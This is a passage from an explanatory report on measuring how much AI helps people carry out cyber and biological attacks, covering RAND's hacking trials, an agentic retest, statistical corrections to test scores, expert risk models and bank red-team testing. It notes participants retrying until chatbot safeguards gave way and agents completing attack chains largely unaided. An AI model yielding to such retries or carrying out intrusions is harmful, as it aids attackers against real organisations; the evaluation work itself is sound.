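Newer models give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes that had misled participants, and suggested, without running a new trial, that one might find more uplift. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a more demanding test, shows that even recent models often fail to produce complete designs for this kind of work. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks that required a full protocol. An experienced biologist would routinely catch most of the errors, but a novice probably would not, and would also find it hard to tell which of ten attempts was the good one.

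### Chatbots in 2025, agents in 2026

In September 2025, shortly after the laboratory trial ended, RAND began a trial on hacking, which AISI had commissioned to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 157 people, some novices and others with technical skills, and gave half of them access to chatbots. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that led from a first foothold to a complete attack.

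Most differences in how often participants completed whole chains were not significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

An uplift of 18 points would matter if it were real, but groups of 39 are too small to measure it precisely. Suppose half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the results would be compatible both with AI giving no help and with it more than doubling the success rate.

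The harder chains have a different problem. Hardly anyone can finish them, so a difference between people with and without AI is hard to detect. If none of 78 people finished a chain, the 95% upper confidence limit on their success rate would still be nearly 4%. AI could therefore have raised the rate from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase, without anyone in the trial finishing the chain.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every task. The chatbots' safeguards blocked requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts. The result therefore applies to models with safeguards, as in RAND's biological exercise, whereas Active Site had switched safeguards off.

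In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer instead of only advising a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved all of them.

| | Trial, September 2025 to January 2026 | Retest, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with chatbots | Claude Code, with a person stepping in when a process got stuck |
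| Models | o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours on the harder challenges | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result | Hardly anyone finished the harder challenges | Solved every challenge, for less than $20 in total |

The retest had no comparison group, but one was hardly necessary for the harder challenges, since almost every human participant had failed them. The cause of the change is less clear, because RAND had both replaced the models and let them act on their own. Some of the older models could already do a good deal on their own. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that Claude finished in the top 3% of PicoCTF, a hacking contest for students, with minimal human help. Anthropic's most advanced model at the time was Sonnet 3.7, which was also available in RAND's trial.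 Anthropic says that in another contest, which lasted several days, Claude solved nearly half the challenges in under an hour.

The people in the trial may therefore have limited the results, since they had to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out correctly. But the comparison is loose, because contest problems are usually separate puzzles, while RAND's chains required participants to complete a whole attack. An experiment could separate the two causes by letting the 2025 models run commands and giving a new group of novices the 2026 models as chatbots.

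No novices took part in the retest either. Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. Their instructions to the model contained no real knowledge of hacking, which supports this conclusion. However, they knew that every challenge had a solution and could recognise when the program was stuck. They admit that some people would find the installation daunting, though they expect chatbots to help with that too.

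At least one model also benefited from changes that a different model had already made to the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about attacks, because intruders could use AI to build on earlier break-ins that the victim has not fully cleaned up. It also means not every run started from the same point as the human participants, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

The most important limitation is that no one defended the targets. Opus 4.6 solved all of RAND's challenges but completed only half the steps on AISI's undefended range, so even RAND's hardest tasks were easier than taking over a small simulated network. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs leave out active defenders, who may also have help from AI, and call for tests that include them. They still think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched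 systems, or soon will be able to. The retest makes this plausible but does not show how many real systems are as weak as those in the challenges.

### How long a result lasts

The first hacking trial's result became outdated because attackers gained access to better tools. The retest does not show that the trial was wrong, because people with chatbots from 2025 did struggle with those challenges and probably would again with the same chatbots. RAND published the first trial on 28 May 2026, a month after the retest had superseded it, and published the retest four weeks later. Someone who read only the first report in early June would have been poorly informed about what attackers could do by then.

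A small sample and an old model need different remedies. If RAND had recruited 1,000 people in 2025, it could have measured the uplift from chatbots much more precisely, but the estimate would have been just as out of date by the following April.

The laboratory trial's results are also becoming outdated. AI companies released four leading models while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. They warned against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, whereas developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

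The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests that developers can repeat for every model. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. The article acknowledges that this works only for releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes models that anyone can download.

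RAND could easily repeat its hacking challenges because it had kept them and a program could do the work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, the resulting paper, lists shared libraries of standard tasks among the emerging solutions to the problems these people face. Standard tasks would make it easier to see whether a change in the result came from the model or from the test. Researchers would still need to recruit new people for laboratory work, because anyone who has already done the tasks is no longer a novice.

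Comparison groups are also becoming harder to recruit. METR (2026), in an update on its trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the trial will underestimate AI's benefit, and METR thinks this has probably happened. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. In Active Site's trial, only four of the 76 people in the group without AI admitted occasionally using it to study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Future trials that ask people to spend eight weeks without AI may have more trouble finding typical novices.

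## From a test result to an estimate about real attacks

Analysts usually have to work with a score from a cyber range or penetration test whose conditions differed from those of the attack they are worried about. They can still use the score if they know how the conditions differed and roughly how much each difference mattered.

### Listing what the test changed

A useful report lists each constraint, the direction in which it pushed the result and how much it mattered, as Van Riper did for Millennium Challenge. It should also give the basis for each judgement, since his grades were mostly opinion. Suppose that an AI model took over a simulated company network in six of ten runs. The list for this invented test might look like this:

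| Condition | Effect on success | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responded to alarms | Raised it | Odds perhaps ten times too high | Runs with and without defenders on another network |
| Limit on tokens | Lowered it | Up to two of the four failures | Logs show two runs still making progress at the limit |
| Evaluators supplied a working account | Raised it | Unknown | No run started without the account |
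| Software ten weeks out of date | Raised it, except compared with companies slow to update | Probably small | No successful run used a flaw repaired in those weeks |

The "unknown" is useful too. It warns the reader that the result covers only intruders who already have an account.

Reporting standards from 2025 and 2026 require reports to state some of the ways a test differs from real use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it state which safeguards were active and how they elicited the model's abilities. For full marks, they also give the limits on time or tokens and, if they tested only an earlier version of the model, estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released version. That estimate gives the size of one difference from real use, but the standard's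 checklist has no item for the direction and size of every difference.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer, since it has evaluators explain which settings and populations the test represents poorly, how this limits generalisation, and how measured performance relates to real consequences. An evaluator could still answer in general terms, without saying whether real-world performance would be higher or lower than measured.

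Official guidance leaves much of the problem to the reader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten member governments and blocs, including the United States and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests resemble actual use as far as is practical, but it does not cover how to interpret the results. It also excludes uplift trials and tests of AI agents, the evaluations that most resemble staged attacks. The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to demonstrate external validity. Developers can do this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

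*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of validity supports in randomised trials and suggests how to word them. For example, it advises against writing that AI improves something without specifying what help participants received and when the study took place.

If evaluators don't estimate the size of an effect that nobody measured, their readers have to guess it, and the readers know less about the test.

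### Discounting and correcting

An analyst who distrusts a test can discount the result, giving it less weight as evidence, or correct it, estimating what it would have been under real conditions. These two approaches can lead to very different answers.

Suppose that before the invented test the analyst considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If *w* is the weight given to each run, the estimate after six successes in ten is

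(6*w* + 1) ÷ (10*w* + 2)

If the analyst counts each run at full weight, the estimate is 58%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Counting each run as only 30% of a run lowers the estimate only slightly, to 56%, but raises the standard deviation to 20 points.

Discounting always pulls the estimate towards what the analyst believed before the test, here 50%, whatever was wrong with the test, so it can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the model had failed all ten runs, the full-weight estimate would be 8%, and discounting would raise it to 20%. But if the test was flawed because it had no defenders, the model's chance of success against a defended network should be lower than 8%.

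To correct for missing defenders, the analyst needs an estimate of their effect. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are convenient for this because the corrected chance always stays between 0 and 100%. A 60% chance of success is odds of 1.5. If defenders cut the odds tenfold, to 0.15, the chance falls to 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13%.

Correcting for the token limit would raise the estimate. If both of the interrupted runs would have succeeded, the model would have scored 80%, and the same tenfold cut in the odds would reduce that to 29%.

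Discounting is still appropriate when nobody can tell which way a fault pushed the result, for instance if the scoring software made random mistakes. Often an analyst needs to correct for a fault whose direction is known and also widen the estimate because its size is uncertain. If defenders might cut the odds by 3 to 30 times, the 60% becomes between 5% and 33%.

The best source for such an odds ratio is an experiment that uses the same attacker on the same network and randomly assigns which runs have defenders. Suppose the attacker wins 12 of 20 runs without defenders and 3 of 20 with them. The odds ratio is (12 ÷ 8) ÷ (3 ÷ 17), or 8.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 39. Applying that interval to the 60% gives a range of 4% to 45%. Even 40 runs, which is a lot for a cyber range, would give only a rough correction.

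If the experiment took place on a different range, its odds ratio depends on one network, one attacker and one set of defenders, just like the score it is supposed to correct. In the experiments with AI defenders described earlier, the defenders stopped every attack on one network and none on the other, so no single ratio could have described both. The effect of defenders may carry over to other networks better than the raw success rate does, but only measurements on several networks could show this.

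A perfect score is especially hard to convert into an estimate for a defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which is compatible with any true success rate from about 78% upwards. If defenders cut the odds of success tenfold, a true rate of 78% would fall to 26%, but a rate of 99% would fall only to 91%. Once a model always beats a range, evaluators need a harder range or real defenders before they can estimate much about its success on a defended network.

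### What attackers choose to do

Even a well-corrected success rate doesn't measure how often attackers try or whom they target. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that AI researchers often treat a high score on hacking tasks as direct evidence of risk, although the score reflects only part of what determines how often an attack will happen and none of its consequences. In their view, attackers adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little skill or helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

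Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing emails cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the email was probably never the hard part. They also cite Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately send unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong thing. But the complaint figures are weak evidence, because they don't show who wrote the emails or how many people fell for them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers may be adopting the tools gradually.

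Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked GPT-4 and two other leading chatbots of the time 100 technical questions that an intruder might ask. The chatbots agreed to help with 90 to 99% of them and answered between a third and just over half correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because this kind of help speeds up existing techniques but does not let a beginner carry out a whole attack. The rating was their judgement rather than a measurement, and it applied only to chatbots. They warned that automating more of an attack could change it. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting that its model had done most of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign.

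Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the scores as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because evidence of adoption appears only once attackers are already using an ability. A capability test can provide an earlier warning, although it cannot be used to predict how many attacks to expect.

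### Turning scores into expected damage

Swanda later worked on a project that tries to estimate the missing factors. It grew out of a pilot by the research group SaferAI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot. At a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts examined five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. For each task, they imagined a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They then considered a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company, and estimated the chance that it would succeed in creating malware with the model's help.

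The organisers told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts raised it to 30–35% with the models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The higher range implies that such a model would multiply the odds of success by 2 to 5.6. Only seven experts answered every question, the researchers excluded two experts' responses because of a misunderstanding, and opinions differed widely. Giving everyone the same starting figure may also have pulled their answers towards it.

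The full project covers nine kinds of attack. For each, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. These are in effect the factors in the earlier formula for expected loss. A computer repeatedly draws values from the estimated ranges and combines them into a distribution of yearly damage. In seven of the nine cases, using the AI of the time increased the estimated damage.

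Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the attacks. For the other attacks, the researchers used language models playing experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare the two, the models' estimates of the additional risk tended to be lower and more certain than the human experts' estimates.

The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success. So experts know least about the factors that a cyber range does not measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

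*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. Where data are scarce, the proposal would let analysts weight each expert's estimate by the expert's own confidence. That could give the most influence to the most confident expert rather than the most accurate. It would be safer to weight experts by their accuracy on earlier questions whose answers are now known.

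Only a few publications provide methods of this kind, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. The main objection to all of these methods is that they rely on expert opinion to get from a benchmark result to an estimate about real attacks, and the experts may all make the same mistake, as the umpires in the SIGMA games may have done.

Multiplying uncertain factors also makes the total more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose that experts' estimate of each of the four factors could be up to three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine (3 to the power √4), so an estimate of $10 million has a range of about $1 million to $90 million. If all four errors run in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81.

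Murray and colleagues reply that experts can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree, which they cannot do with a verdict of "moderate risk". This is a good reason to build such models even if the first estimates are inaccurate. But a numerical model can look more reliable than the opinions it is based on, particularly to someone who sees only the total.

### Threat-led tests of banks

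Evaluators can also make the test more like a real attack, so that there is less to correct. European financial authorities have done this with banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. Those that meet certain criteria must undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). Despite the name, this is a red-team exercise. The European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees the tests at the largest banks, has adopted the TIBER-EU framework for these tests. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, according to the ECB's guide for these banks (ECB, 2025).

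Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a threat intelligence company spends about four to six weeks studying which attackers are likely to target the bank, how they work, and what they could find out about its staff and systems. It uses this research to develop attack scenarios, and the bank selects at least three. Together, these must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the confidentiality of information. One scenario may use methods that no known attacker has tried, which partly makes up for basing the others on past attacks.

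The red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, compared with two weeks for CISA's standard assessments. Only a small control team inside the bank, which acts as a white cell, knows about the test, so the bank's defenders have no reason to be more alert than usual. The test is meant to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses, and there is no pass or fail.

The ECB acknowledges that the testers still face limits that criminals do not. Real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law. To compensate, the control team may give the testers "leg-ups", such as an account or information about a system. It should not switch off security controls or hand over the target. The test report needs to record each leg-up and the step it replaced, as with the computer that CISA's team received at Organisation B.

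The ECB justifies the design by its realism, which is a good reason to expect better predictions. The test keeps the real network, the real staff and their ordinary level of attention, which most cyber ranges leave out. But this argument rests on the test's design. To show that such tests predict incidents better than ordinary penetration tests do, researchers would have to compare the results of both with later incidents at the banks.

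That comparison would be difficult. The tests produce no single score, and banks repair the weaknesses the testers find. The sample would also be small. Suppose researchers could sort 100 banks into a weaker and a stronger half by their test results, and the weaker half then had serious incidents at a rate of 10% a year instead of 5%. Over the three years between tests, about 27% of the weaker banks and 14% of the stronger ones would have at least one incident. Even with a difference that large, the researchers would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting a statistically significant result.

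### Scoring forecasts against incidents

Analysts can check their methods by recording a probability forecast about real attacks before a test, revising it afterwards and scoring both forecasts once the outcomes are known. If the revised forecasts do no better, the test has not improved their predictions, though it may still have helped to find weaknesses. Developers who follow McCaslin and colleagues' standard already state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they recorded this in advance. They also predict near-term performance, but these predictions are about what models will be able to do, not what attackers will do with them.

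A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a successful attack counts as 1 and a failed one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that before seeing the invented test with six successes in ten, an analyst expected 30% of attacks on defended networks to succeed. Criminals later attack 50 such networks and succeed at ten.

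| Forecast | Chance of success | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 0.170 |
| Test taken at face value | 60% | 0.320 |
| Test discounted to 30% weight, with a uniform prior | 56% | 0.290 |
| Test corrected for missing defenders | 13% | 0.165 |

Taking the test result at face value would have made the analyst's forecast much worse, while correcting the result first would have improved the forecast slightly, although 13% was still too low.

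In practice, nobody has a complete list of failed attacks, because many go unnoticed or unreported. Forecasters could instead predict the number of incidents, but the total can be correct because two errors cancel out. An analyst who expects 40 attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would forecast about five incidents. Ten attempts with a 50% chance would also produce about five, even though the analyst badly overestimated the attackers' interest and underestimated their skill. Separate forecasts for the number of attempts and the chance of success would reveal both errors, at least for organisations that keep good records of attempts and their outcomes.

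The forecast also has to specify in advance what counts as an incident, who decides and by what date. For AI systems the date should be close, because RAND's hacking result was out of date within months. A good test may also prevent the attack it predicts, if the organisation repairs the weakness in time. Analysts can allow for this by recording one probability that assumes the repair is made and another that assumes it is not, then scoring only the one that applies.
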